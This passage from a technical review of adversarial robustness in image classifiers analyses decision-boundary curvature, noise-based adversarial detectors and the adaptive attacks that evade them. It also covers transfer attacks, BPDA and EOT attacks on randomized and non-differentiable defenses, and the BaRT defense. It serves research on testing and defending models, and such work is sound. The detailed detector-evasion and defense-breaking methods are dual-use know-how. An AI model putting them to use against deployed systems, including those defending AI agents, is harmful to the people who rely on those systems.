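The recovery rates give stronger evidence about curvature. For an image at distance m beyond a flat boundary, the recovery probability Φ(−m/σ) never exceeds one half. This limit holds for any noise distribution in which e and −e are equally likely. If adding e moves the image across the boundary to the correct side, adding −e moves it further into the wrong side, so at most half of all draws can succeed.

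The argument extends to several classes. In a linear classifier, the region of the correct class is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A plane can separate any adversarial image outside a convex region from that region, and symmetric noise moves the image across the plane at most half the time. A recovery rate near 90% therefore rules out a convex region for the correct class, at least for most of the images. The argument assumes that each image is classified from a single noisy copy, without voting, and that values are not clipped at 0 and 1, because clipping would make the noise slightly asymmetric. It does not apply to rounding or compression, whose changes are not symmetric noise.

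How sharply must the boundary curve? Suppose that it bends away from the adversarial image, so that the wrong class forms a bulge with the image just inside its tip. Let K be the sum of the boundary's curvatures over all directions along its surface. If many directions contribute to K, the bend adds a nearly constant ½σ²K to the movement toward the correct class, and the recovery probability becomes

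P(recovery) ≈ Φ(σK/2 − m/σ).

With σ = 0.03 and an image 0.003 beyond the boundary, a 90% recovery rate requires K to be about 92. If K is spread evenly over some 3,000 directions, the curvature in each is 0.03, the same as that of a circle with radius 33. The noise has a length of only 1.66, and over that length the boundary curves away by about 0.04.

The decision boundary need not be sharply curved in any one direction, because slight curvature in thousands of directions adds up. The same recovery rate could come from a thin region of the wrong class that is sharply curved in a few directions. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, computed for the difference between the correct and adversarial scores, would help distinguish these explanations, but Dziedzic and Krishnan report only the largest eigenvalue.

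### The boundary seen from clean images

Two groups reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that boundaries are nearly flat, by studying noise around natural images.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the smallest change that causes an error with the amount of random noise needed to cause one. They proved that for a linear classifier with d input values, a change in a random direction must be on the order of √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change to cause an error. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. If the attacker can search for the worst change within a random set of m directions, the factor falls to √(d/m), which is 10 when m is 1% of d.

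The theorem also holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues define curvature at a point on the boundary by the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits on either side of it. A smaller ball means greater curvature. The permitted curvature is proportional to 1/(r · d), so it shrinks as images get larger. This is because, at a noise length of √d · r, a boundary with curvature k in every direction departs from a flat one by about ½k · d · r², which is small compared with r only if k is well below 2/(d · r). Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates closely fit several deep networks, which suggests that the boundaries have low curvature near natural images.

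The theorem also partly explains why weak noise can undo an adversarial example. A minimal adversarial example lies so close to the correct class that even 55 times that distance is a small amount of noise, so weak noise can reach the boundary. But the theorem allows movement both ways along the random direction, while a defender's noise moves the image only one way. If the boundary had no curvature, the noise would move the image toward the correct class half the time.

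Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in reverse. If a linear model misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies of an image, the nearest error lies at distance

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If a linear model has an error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the image. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies are typically 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Small adversarial changes therefore exist even for a linear model that makes few mistakes under noise, and a strangely shaped boundary is not needed to explain them.

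To test this on neural networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate for each test image and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images lay close to the linear prediction, but individual cases differed more. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted 0.246. The targeted attack succeeded at 0.189, and an untargeted attack found another error at 0.024.

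These pictures of the boundary differ less than they seem to. A retreat of 0.04 over a distance of 1.66 would be hard to see in Ford and colleagues' two-dimensional slices, which span several units. But the same bend could not continue much further out. At σ = 0.1, a total curvature of 92 would move the boundary back by 0.46, twice the distance of 0.23 in their example, and errors under noise would almost disappear instead of reaching 1%. If both sets of results are right, the bend must be local to the adversarial image. This is plausible because an attack that searches for the nearest point of a wrong class tends to find places where that class protrudes toward the original image.

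### How the instability depends on the attack

A search for the smallest change ends near the tip of the protrusion, where noise can most easily move the image back out. With the total curvature kept at 92, an image 0.3 beyond the boundary would need Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.096 for a 90% chance of recovery. Weaker noise than that lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by more than 20 points, so even if the boundary were as curved as before, no noise level would have both recovered the image reliably and preserved clean accuracy.

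Raising the attack's confidence setting κ moves the image deeper in this way. Dziedzic and Krishnan ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ at 0, 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that higher settings gave smaller gradients for the adversarial class and more confident wrong predictions. At very high attack strength, however, a setting of 10 already gave almost 100% confidence, so the relation was not perfectly regular. They also recovered fewer images after targeted attacks, which lower the loss of one chosen class, than after untargeted ones.

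As the attack's lead grows, the gradient anomaly should disappear well before the instability does. With two classes, the loss gradient for the leading class contains the factor 1/(1 + e^κ), where κ is now the lead the attack achieves. This factor is 0.5 at a tie and about 0.00005 at a lead of 10. If the scores change at a steady rate, the distance back to the boundary grows only in proportion to the lead. So an adversarial image can have a tiny loss gradient and still be close enough to the boundary for noise to undo it.

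### Noise as a test for adversarial images

A defender can also look for instability without relying on the noise to correct the label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector that adds noise to an image many times and records how the class scores move. For the predicted class y and each other class k, it computes

D(k) = average of [z(k) − z(y)] under noise − [z(k) − z(y)] without noise.

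Suppose the network scores an altered image of a frog at 9 for "truck" and 6 for "frog". Under noise, the average scores are 6 and 5.5. "Truck" still leads, but its lead shrinks from 3 to 0.5, so D(frog) is 2.5. The detector compares this value with the shifts measured on clean images that the network labels "truck". If the shift is unusually large, the detector flags the image and relabels it as the class whose shift exceeds its threshold by the most.

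Against PGD with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1% of adversarial images from a wide residual network and flagged 0.2% of clean ones. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, it detected at least 99.6% on five networks, with false alarm rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. A small classifier trained on the shifts then corrected most of the labels, giving the CIFAR-10 network an accuracy of 92.7% on attacked images and 96.0% on clean ones. The method takes considerable computation because Roth and colleagues drew 256 noisy copies for each type and strength of noise, although they report that a single well-chosen type with fewer copies worked nearly as well.

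Roth and colleagues found that adversarial images were farther from the nearest boundary than natural ones, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. This complicates the idea that adversarial images are unstable because they lie close to the boundary. The direction in which noise moved the scores distinguished the adversarial images. The distance from an adversarial image to its original was about 7.5% of the distance to its nearest other neighbour in the training or test set. They concluded that an adversarial image sits in a cone-shaped region surrounded by the natural class.

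For these PGD examples, noise raised the correct class's probability faster than any other class's, but never made it the highest, so noise alone did not recover the label in general. Dziedzic and Krishnan did recover labels after PGD, probably because they had tuned the attack to stay close to the original image, while Roth and colleagues allowed it a perturbation budget large enough to succeed on almost every image.

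### Adversarial images that behave like clean ones

Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and averages the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the input. On the wide residual network, the detection rate fell to 71.4%, with a 4.5% false alarm rate, and accuracy after correction fell to 56.0%. They considered these rates remarkably high against an informed attacker.

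Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explained why this attack was too weak. They split the shift for each competing class k into two parts:

D(k) = [average of z(k) − z(y) under noise] + [z(y) − z(k) without noise].

The first part is large when noise often changes the prediction, and the second is large when the network is very confident in its original prediction. A minimal Carlini–Wagner example has a large first part and a small second part because it lies close to the decision boundary. PGD examples have a large second part because the network is abnormally confident in them. Averaging PGD over noise reduces the first part but not the second. The detector therefore detects two kinds of abnormal image, and an attacker can evade it with an image whose confidence and resistance to noise are both ordinary.

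The attack used PGD to match the classifier's scores for a clean image of another class, instead of maximizing the wrong class's probability. It averaged this new objective over noise. It fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the resulting images.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently found a similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019). They computed the average scores of clean images in the target class, with and without noise, and made adversarial images that imitate both averages. All attacks in this comparison had a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but the networks and noise settings differed.

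| Attack | Study | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, unaware of the detector | Roth and colleagues | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| PGD averaged over noise | Roth and colleagues | 71.4% | 4.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss, unaware | Hosseini and colleagues | 99.9% | 5% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss averaged over noise | Hosseini and colleagues | 48.8% | 5% |
| Imitating average clean scores | Hosseini and colleagues | 2.2% | 5% |
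| Matching the scores of one clean image | Tramèr and colleagues | 17% | not given |
| The same, averaged over noise | Tramèr and colleagues | 0% | not given |

Hosseini and colleagues then plotted the class probabilities around their images. Examples made with the Carlini–Wagner loss showed the cone that Roth and colleagues had described, with a range of noise strengths at which the correct class was the most probable. The imitating examples showed no cone, as the correct class did not become the most probable at any noise strength, and they were nearly as resistant to noise as clean images. The attacker needed a different objective but no larger budget, so the instability is a property of the points where standard attacks stop, not of adversarial examples in general.

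The same experiment shows that a higher target confidence does not always make an adversarial example robust to noise. The Carlini–Wagner examples in these plots were generated with a target confidence margin of κ = 50, far above that of a minimal attack, and noise could still return them to the correct class. The budget may have stopped many of them from reaching that margin.

Hosseini and colleagues trained a small network to recognize the imitating examples from their scores, and it caught 62.7% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%. When the attacker included this detector in the attack objective, detection fell to 1.7%. Retraining the detector did not help for long. After 25 rounds of alternately attacking and retraining it, a new attack still reduced detection to 2.9%.

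Tramèr and colleagues expected score matching to work poorly against an adversarially trained network, because a small change to an image of one class can rarely make such a network produce the scores of another class. They left open, as an exercise, how well the noise test works on such a network and whether there is a better attack on the two defenses combined.

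## Transfer experiments with attackers who guess the defense

A partially informed attacker has to guess which perturbation the defender uses. The attacker builds adversarial examples that survive the guessed perturbation and submits them to a model that may use a different one. If the examples still work, the defender gains little by keeping the choice of perturbation secret. Dziedzic and Krishnan claimed that such attacks transfer.

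*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a similar experiment, so the setting was not as new as they believed. The paper studies networks that label every pixel of an image, and it tests adversarial changes made for one input transformation under others. Some changes transferred poorly to images in greyscale or with randomly altered colours, while changes made for greyscale transferred best. Because some changes did transfer, a defender could not rely only on keeping the transformation secret.

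### Accuracy when the attacker guesses

Dziedzic and Krishnan gave the attacker full access to the network. The attacker placed the assumed channel in front of the network and ran the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack for 100 iterations, with five search steps for the constant c. The tests used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 3,000 ImageNet images. On both datasets, Fourier compression was 30%, SVD compression was 50%, rounding was to 4 bits, Laplace noise was 0.03 and uniform noise was 0.04. Gaussian noise was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on ImageNet.

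Each row below is a perturbation the defender used, and each column is one the attacker assumed. The cells give the remaining CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, so a low number means the attack worked.

| Defender uses | No attack | Fourier | Rounding | SVD | Gaussian | Uniform | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 93.32 | 0.20 | 3.85 | 1.99 | 4.45 | 3.45 | 3.05 |
| Rounding | 93.01 | 80.75 | 0.70 | 47.96 | 48.70 | 30.30 | 23.35 |
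| SVD | 93.12 | 83.05 | 43.60 | 0.77 | 44.80 | 30.60 | 24.60 |
| Gaussian | 92.53 | 81.15 | 47.30 | 46.52 | 51.50 | 30.15 | 23.80 |
| Uniform | 91.60 | 79.65 | 60.45 | 62.87 | 61.75 | 48.05 | 39.15 |
| Laplace | 91.35 | 78.70 | 62.35 | 65.75 | 60.15 | 51.55 | 46.70 |

For example, an attacker who assumes rounding leaves 43.60% accuracy if the defender uses SVD and 0.70% if the defender does use rounding. The paper labels the "No attack" figures "Empty". This appears to mean unattacked images, because the paper reports that Fourier-based examples cause a drop of at most 12.26 points, which is the difference between 93.01 and 80.75.

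How much a guess helps the attacker depends on which perturbation they pick. Examples made against Laplace noise leave an average of 23% accuracy on the other five defenses, while examples made against Fourier compression leave 81%, close to the 85% that a well-tuned defense recovers against an attacker who knows nothing about it. Fourier compression at 30% is also the easiest defense to defeat, since examples made against any other perturbation leave less than 5% accuracy on it.

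Among the three kinds of noise, the stronger ones produce examples that transfer better. Laplace noise lowers clean accuracy the most and produces the examples that transfer best, followed by uniform and then Gaussian noise. Dziedzic and Krishnan attribute the better transfer from uniform noise than from Gaussian noise to its higher setting, 0.04 against 0.03. Taken literally, these settings would make the Gaussian noise stronger. On a CIFAR-10 image, uniform noise between −0.04 and 0.04 has an L2 length of about 1.28, while Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.03 has a length of about 1.66. But uniform noise lowered clean accuracy more, and on ImageNet, where both settings were 0.04, the two gave almost identical results. The code may therefore have scaled them to equal strength at equal settings, in which case the explanation holds.

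The recovery window would produce the same pattern. An example that stays misclassified under strong noise must lie well inside the wrong class, so a weaker perturbation is unlikely to move it back. Examples made against a weak perturbation can lie close to the class boundary, where a stronger perturbation still moves them back to the correct class.

The tables do not give the distortion of the attacks, so larger distortion could also explain their success. An attacker unaware of these defenses can also defeat them by distorting the image more. To show that the guess itself helps, the experiment would have needed a comparison with equally distorted examples made without guessing the defense.

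### The ImageNet results

The ImageNet network labels 76.13% of clean images correctly.

| Defender uses | Fourier | Rounding | SVD | Gaussian | Uniform | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.10 | 0.17 | 12.02 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounding | 75.50 | 1.16 | 72.33 | 26.67 | 26.71 | 18.59 |
| SVD | 75.83 | 6.77 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 6.99 | 4.16 |
| Gaussian | 77.04 | 62.60 | 72.79 | 58.68 | 58.48 | 29.76 |
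| Uniform | 77.49 | 62.04 | 72.52 | 58.62 | 59.06 | 29.84 |
| Laplace | 76.29 | 65.46 | 73.09 | 64.95 | 64.59 | 50.00 |

Laplace noise is again the attacker's best guess, leaving an average accuracy of 17% under the other five defenses. Fourier compression is useless as a guess, because accuracy under the other defenses stays about as high as on clean inputs. SVD is nearly as bad a guess, leaving accuracy at 72% to 73% under rounding and all three kinds of noise. Transfer also depends on direction, since examples made against rounding reduce accuracy under SVD to 6.77%, but examples made against SVD leave accuracy under rounding at 72.33%.

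The tables support only a narrower claim, that an attacker who assumes a strong perturbation can do considerable damage without knowing the real one. An attacker who assumed SVD or Fourier compression would have achieved almost nothing against a noise defense on ImageNet.

### The limit of one adaptive step

Dziedzic and Krishnan write that the Laplace-based attack fully breaks the deterministic defenses and mostly breaks the random ones, with a maximum accuracy of about 23.8%. In their CIFAR-10 table, however, 23.80% is the accuracy with Gaussian noise, the lowest of the three random defenses. Accuracy is 39.15% with uniform noise and 46.70% with Laplace noise. Rounding and SVD keep 23.35% and 24.60% accuracy, so the attack fully breaks only Fourier compression.

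The surviving accuracy is partly due to a deliberately weak attack. Dziedzic and Krishnan restricted the attacker to a single adaptive step, which their supplement describes as optimizing for a single noise injection. This restriction doesn't hinder an attack on a deterministic channel, because one pass shows exactly what the defender's model will do, whereas a random channel may give a different output on the next pass.

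Suppose an adversarial example fools the noisy classifier on 30% of draws. If the attacker checks each candidate on a single draw, this example passes 30% of the time, and an attack that checks many candidates will soon accept one like it. The defender's next draw then gives the correct label 70% of the time. If the attacker instead requires the classifier to be wrong on most of 15 draws, the same example passes only about 5% of the time, and the search has to continue until it finds a more reliable one.

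In both tables, wrongly guessing Laplace noise produces a stronger attack on the Gaussian defense than correctly guessing Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, examples made against Gaussian noise leave the defense with 51.50% accuracy, while those made against Laplace noise leave it with only 23.80%. On ImageNet the figures are 58.68% and 29.76%. If the attack is thorough, a correct guess should do at least as well as a wrong one. Luck in a single noise draw would explain the discrepancy. The stronger Laplace noise probably forced the search past examples it would otherwise have accepted after one lucky draw.

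A more thorough attacker passes each candidate through the noise at least as many times as the defender does, and counts a success only when the most frequent label is wrong. Further iterations reduce the distortion. Dziedzic and Krishnan report that such an attack can drive the accuracy of noise defenses on CIFAR-10 to 0%, while an attack optimized for a single injection can leave it at 40% or more. Both transfer tables use the one-step attack, so they understate what a more thorough attacker could do against random defenses. They also can't show whether an attack based on a poor guess, such as SVD, would improve with more effort.

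### Whether knowing the defense still helps

Later work supports the idea that different perturbations share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes a PGD attack that averages gradients over random draws and uses one stand-in defense, a diffusion model that removes noise from images. The resulting examples transferred to mean filtering, Gaussian filtering, JPEG and several diffusion-based defenses, and did better than examples from attacks designed for diffusion-based defenses. The result depends on choosing a suitable stand-in, much as Dziedzic and Krishnan's result depends on choosing Laplace noise.

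Knowing the exact defense can still help an attacker a great deal. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defenses on images of web pages given to AI agents. Against an attacker who did not know the defense, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with Gaussian noise. When the attacker knew the defense, accuracy fell to 8.3% with JPEG compression and 12.1% with Gaussian noise. The test used only 60 pages, so the margins of error are wide, but for each defense the intervals for the two attackers do not overlap. The experiment compares no knowledge with full knowledge, so it doesn't show how much of the gap a good guess would close.

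### Transfer from one network to another

In these CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tables, the attacker had the defender's network and lacked only the perturbation. Most research on transfer concerns an attacker who also lacks the network and builds adversarial examples on a surrogate, a different network trained for the same task.

Minimal adversarial examples often fail to transfer. In *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) argued that transfer is not guaranteed, because it depends on how far the attack pushes an example past the decision boundary. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to a network's parameters raised its accuracy on minimal examples by as much as 74.2%. They also pointed out that no defense can hold if the attacker can change an image without limit. In line with this, *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021)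 reports that JPEG compression and total variance minimization hardly helped against stronger examples transferred from one ResNet to another.

Recent transfer attacks use large budgets, commonly 16/255 per colour value. On a 299 × 299 image, changing every value by the full budget produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 32, twice that of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.03. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several such attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. It introduced the Adversarial Flatness Attack, which searches for images around which the loss stays high in every direction, so that a small shift does not undo the error. GI-MI is an older attack that uses momentum, a running average of past gradients. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent, so higher numbers are worse for the defender.

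| Attack | Surrogate | Random resizing and padding | JPEG | Rounding | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-MI | Inception-v3 | 57.6 | 48.8 | 56.0 | 20.5 |
| Adversarial Flatness | Inception-v3 | 91.3 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 44.0 |
| GI-MI | ResNet-50 | 47.4 | 81.7 | 92.4 | 21.6 |
| Adversarial Flatness | ResNet-50 | 83.4 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 49.3 |

Examples made on a ResNet-50 surrogate nearly always got past JPEG and rounding, which suggests that the defended model was a ResNet-50 or something very similar. If so, these two defenses barely lowered the new attack's success rate, because its examples made on Inception-v3 fooled an undefended ResNet-50 89.9% of the time. Only randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, stopped more than half of the Inception-v3 examples.

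Random resizing and padding looks far stronger in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2025). With the same budget and an Inception-v3 surrogate, the paper's attack, which averages gradients over several resolutions of the image, succeeded only 25.3% of the time. The difference probably comes from the network behind the defense. For each of the six attacks compared, the success rate against random resizing was less than two points away from the rate against an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet with no resizing. The original competition entry combined resizing with adversarial training, and these figures suggest that the training supplied nearly all of the resistance.

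JPEG and rounding also do little against transferred examples in other tasks. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that JPEG at quality 90 and rounding to 6 bits, both mild settings, had a limited effect on attacks against networks that segment images or locate objects. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested stronger settings with an attack on six commercial models that take images and text. The attack's success rate was 80.3% against JPEG at quality 75 and 77.8% against rounding to 4 bits. A learned purifier, a network trained to clean images, reduced it to 58.7%.

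### Resizing as part of the attack

Attackers also use these transformations. In input diversity, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the image with probability p before computing each gradient. The attack raises the average of L(T(x), y), where T is the random transformation, instead of L(x, y), so that the adversarial change depends less on the details of one network. The random resizing defense uses the same operation, but including it in the attack gave no special advantage in the comparison by Guo and colleagues. Adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 with input diversity succeeded against random resizing only 8.0% of the time, the lowest rate of the six attacks.

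In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found that whether input diversity helps transfer depends on how the surrogate was trained. Researchers have usually assumed that it helps. Jiang and Chen attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255 and tested the attacked images on four undefended networks of other designs. Resizing at every step raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate was an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

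Very little adversarial training is enough to reverse the effect. Against one target, resizing added 13.0 points for an ordinary surrogate but subtracted 5.5 points for one adversarially trained with a budget of 0.5/255, and 12.5 points for one trained at 2/255. Against a second target, the point at which the effect reversed was less clear. On CIFAR-10, with p at 0.5, ordinary surrogates gained two to four points and adversarially trained ones lost about four. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the effect nearly vanished.

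To explain this, Jiang and Chen measured how stable each surrogate's gradient is. They compared the gradient at an image with the gradients at K slightly altered copies, x + ξₖ:

consistency = (1/K) · Σ cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + ξₖ) ).

A value of 1 means all the gradients point the same way. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored about 0.64 and the adversarially trained one 0.98. Resizing shifts the gradient on both kinds of network, but the adversarially trained network has little noise for averaging over resized copies to remove. Jiang and Chen present this only as a possible explanation.

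An adversarially trained surrogate gives the stronger attack even with resizing, at 65.7% success against 58.6%. But leaving resizing on lowers its success rate by ten points, so researchers who test a defense this way will overestimate it. Turning resizing off may not help against every target. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the loss from resizing disappeared when the target was itself adversarially trained.

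## White-box tests of hand-designed transformations

An attacker who knows the defense still needs a gradient that accounts for it. Rounding, JPEG compression and image quilting have no useful gradient, and a random defense has a different gradient on every draw. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for missing gradients and Expectation over Transformation (EOT) for random ones.

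### Attacking a step that has no gradient

Rounding to 4 bits turns a colour value of 0.43 into 0.40. Raising the value by 0.001 leaves the result at 0.40, so the derivative is zero and PGD has no direction in which to change the value. Raising it by 0.004 instead pushes it past the midpoint between two permitted values, and the result jumps to 0.467. The attacker can therefore still change the rounded image, but can't use the derivative to work out how.

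BPDA keeps the real transformation when the attacker runs the network forward, and replaces it only when computing the gradient. With the simplest replacement, one step of the attack works like this:

1. Apply the real transformation C to the current image x to get C(x).
2. Run the network on C(x) and compute the gradient of the loss there.
3. Update x with that gradient, as if C had left the image unchanged.

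In symbols, the attacker uses the approximation

∇ₓ L( f(C(x)), y ) ≈ ∇L( f(z), y ) at z = C(x).

The approximation works because a useful defense has to keep the image recognizable, so C(x) stays close to x. If increasing a pixel's value in the rounded image would raise the loss, the attacker increases that pixel in x until the rounded value jumps. Individual steps are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients.

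Some transformations change the image's format so much that the attacker needs a different stand-in. Thermometer encoding, a deterministic defense, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. On CIFAR-10, the defended model kept 50% accuracy against the gradient attack its designers built for it, at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a smooth ramp, and their attack reduced accuracy to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

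The attack has to keep the real transformation in the forward pass. When a stand-in replaced it in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times weaker against another.

### Averaging gradients over random draws

A random defense draws a new transformation t from a distribution T each time it classifies an image. The attacker knows T but not which draw the defender will make. EOT therefore looks for a change δ, within the budget, that maximizes the average loss over all possible draws:

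J(δ) = E[ L( f(t(x + δ)), y ) ], with t drawn from T.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from m fresh draws:

∇J(δ) ≈ (1/m) · Σ ∇L( f(tⱼ(x + δ)), y ).

The gradient for one draw combines a part that all draws share with a part specific to that draw. Averaging the gradients over many draws tends to cancel the specific parts. The attacker needs the shared part because the defender will classify the image with a new draw.

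The parts of the gradient specific to each draw cancel slowly when averaged. If the gradient at one pixel has standard deviation s across draws, the average of m draws has an error of about s/√m. Suppose the true average gradient at a pixel is 0.1 and s is 1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and one draw gives the correct sign 54% of the time, 100 draws 84% of the time, and 400 draws 98% of the time. Each draw requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a step with 400 draws takes 400 times as much computation as a step with one.

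### How the early transformation defenses fell

Guo and colleagues had tried white-box attacks on their own defenses without success, which they attributed to the attacker's lack of access to the random draws. Athalye and colleagues then broke each of the five transformations separately. They used EOT on random cropping, BPDA with the identity function as the substitute on rounding and JPEG, and both techniques on total variance minimization and image quilting. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the attack made the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label every time, and accuracy under the strongest defense fell to 0%. In the original tests, the defenses had kept up to 60% accuracy against the strongest attack.

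The paper's text gives the attack's root-mean-square change as 0.05 per colour value, but its summary table gives 0.005. The table is probably correct, because the text also describes the change as 1% of the image's L2 norm. Colour values in photographs are typically around half the maximum, so 1% is about 0.005. Athalye and colleagues note that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how the defender quilts.

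Random resizing and padding, from Xie's group, had looked strong because the group's best attack targeted only a small set of fixed resizing patterns at once. That attack reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images the network had originally classified correctly. Xie's group considered an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible", but the defense has only 12,528 patterns in total, because it resizes the image to between 299 and 330 pixels and places it in a 331 × 331 frame.

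An attack on a few fixed patterns tends to exploit their details and fail on others. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) draws new patterns at every step, so the perturbation has to work across the distribution of patterns. With perturbations limited to 0.031 (about 8/255), EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws.

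Attacking Fourier compression requires neither technique, because multiplying an image's frequencies by a fixed mask is a linear operation whose gradient the attacker can compute exactly. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's experiments, accuracy under this kind of compression fell from as much as 50% to 0% when the attacker took the compression into account.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

After these breaks, some researchers tried to strengthen random defenses by adding more randomness. Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) in 2019. For each classification, BaRT picks several types of transformation, such as blurring, swirls and cropping, from a pool of about 25. It gives each a random strength and applies them in random order. The defender transforms several copies of the image this way and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions.

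Choosing 10 of the 26 transformation types and ordering them gives about 19 trillion possible sequences, not counting the random strengths. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, report that BaRT's designers claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Robust accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the adversarially trained network must have scored below 4.2%, which is a weak baseline.

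BaRT's designers had tested it with BPDA by training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and computing gradients through these networks. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense and repeated this attack, along with others that computed gradients differently. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and trained the classifier on transformed images. Every attack used PGD with EOT, a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under each attack.

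| Gradient used for the transformations | Nearly full BaRT | Differentiable types only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Learned imitations for most types | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, learned imitations elsewhere | 25.24% | not applicable |
| Exact for all types | not possible | 26.06% |

The attack that used learned imitations of the transformations was the weakest, weaker even than the one that treated every transformation as if it did nothing. When the attacker used exact gradients where they existed, BaRT lost more than half of the accuracy it had appeared to keep under the original kind of test.

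Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons why the imitations failed. Each imitation network had six layers with small filters, so an output pixel could depend only on input pixels within about 11 positions, but cropping and enlarging a 224 × 224-pixel image moves content much further. Training may also have stopped at a poor solution. The imitations had learned from untouched images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. Finally, the attacker multiplies the derivatives of ten transformations together, so one bad approximation can ruin the whole gradient.

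The training objective is another likely cause. It trained the networks to match a transformation's output, but the attack depends on the transformation's slope. All the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, but an error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1 per colour value, which is larger than the attack budget of 0.063. A network can therefore have an error below 0.01 and still respond wrongly to changes as small as the attacker's.

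The results are evidence against using learned approximations in BPDA, not against BPDA in general. BPDA can also use the identity function as its approximation, and this was good enough to break rounding and JPEG. The identity is less suitable for BaRT because BaRT also moves pixels. After a crop or a swirl, the identity assigns each gradient value to the wrong place in the original image.

### A stronger attack on a tuned defense

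BaRT may have failed because its transformations were poorly chosen, so Sitawarin and colleagues built the most robust version they could. They drew on 33 types of transformation and tuned the probability or strength of each with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. They replaced steps that lacked useful gradients with smooth versions in the defense itself. Rounding, for example, became round(v) + (v − round(v))³. The classifier averaged its class probabilities over 20 transformed copies of each image.

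With exact gradients available, the main remaining obstacle was their variance. For a smooth and convex problem, gradient descent with noisy gradients has an error on the order of

1/T + σ/√T

after T steps, where σ measures the noise. Attacks on neural networks are not convex, so the formula is only a guide, but it suggests that halving the noise saves about as much work as quadrupling the number of steps. The new attack reduced or averaged out the noise in several ways.

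The loss changed first. Standard EOT computes the cross-entropy loss on each transformed copy and then averages the losses. The new attack averages the network's scores over the copies and then maximizes

(highest average score of a wrong class) − (average score of the correct class).

Cross-entropy has almost no gradient on a copy that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, so a few copies that the network classifies less confidently can dominate the average gradient and make it fluctuate. With the new loss, every copy contributes fully to the average.

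In a ResNet, skip connections add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so the gradient flows back both through the block and around it. The next change to the attack halves the part that flows through the blocks. This method comes from research on transferring attacks between networks. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that it applies here because a random defense resembles an endless collection of networks, and an attack on some of them has to transfer to the others. Three other transfer techniques mostly made the attack weaker.

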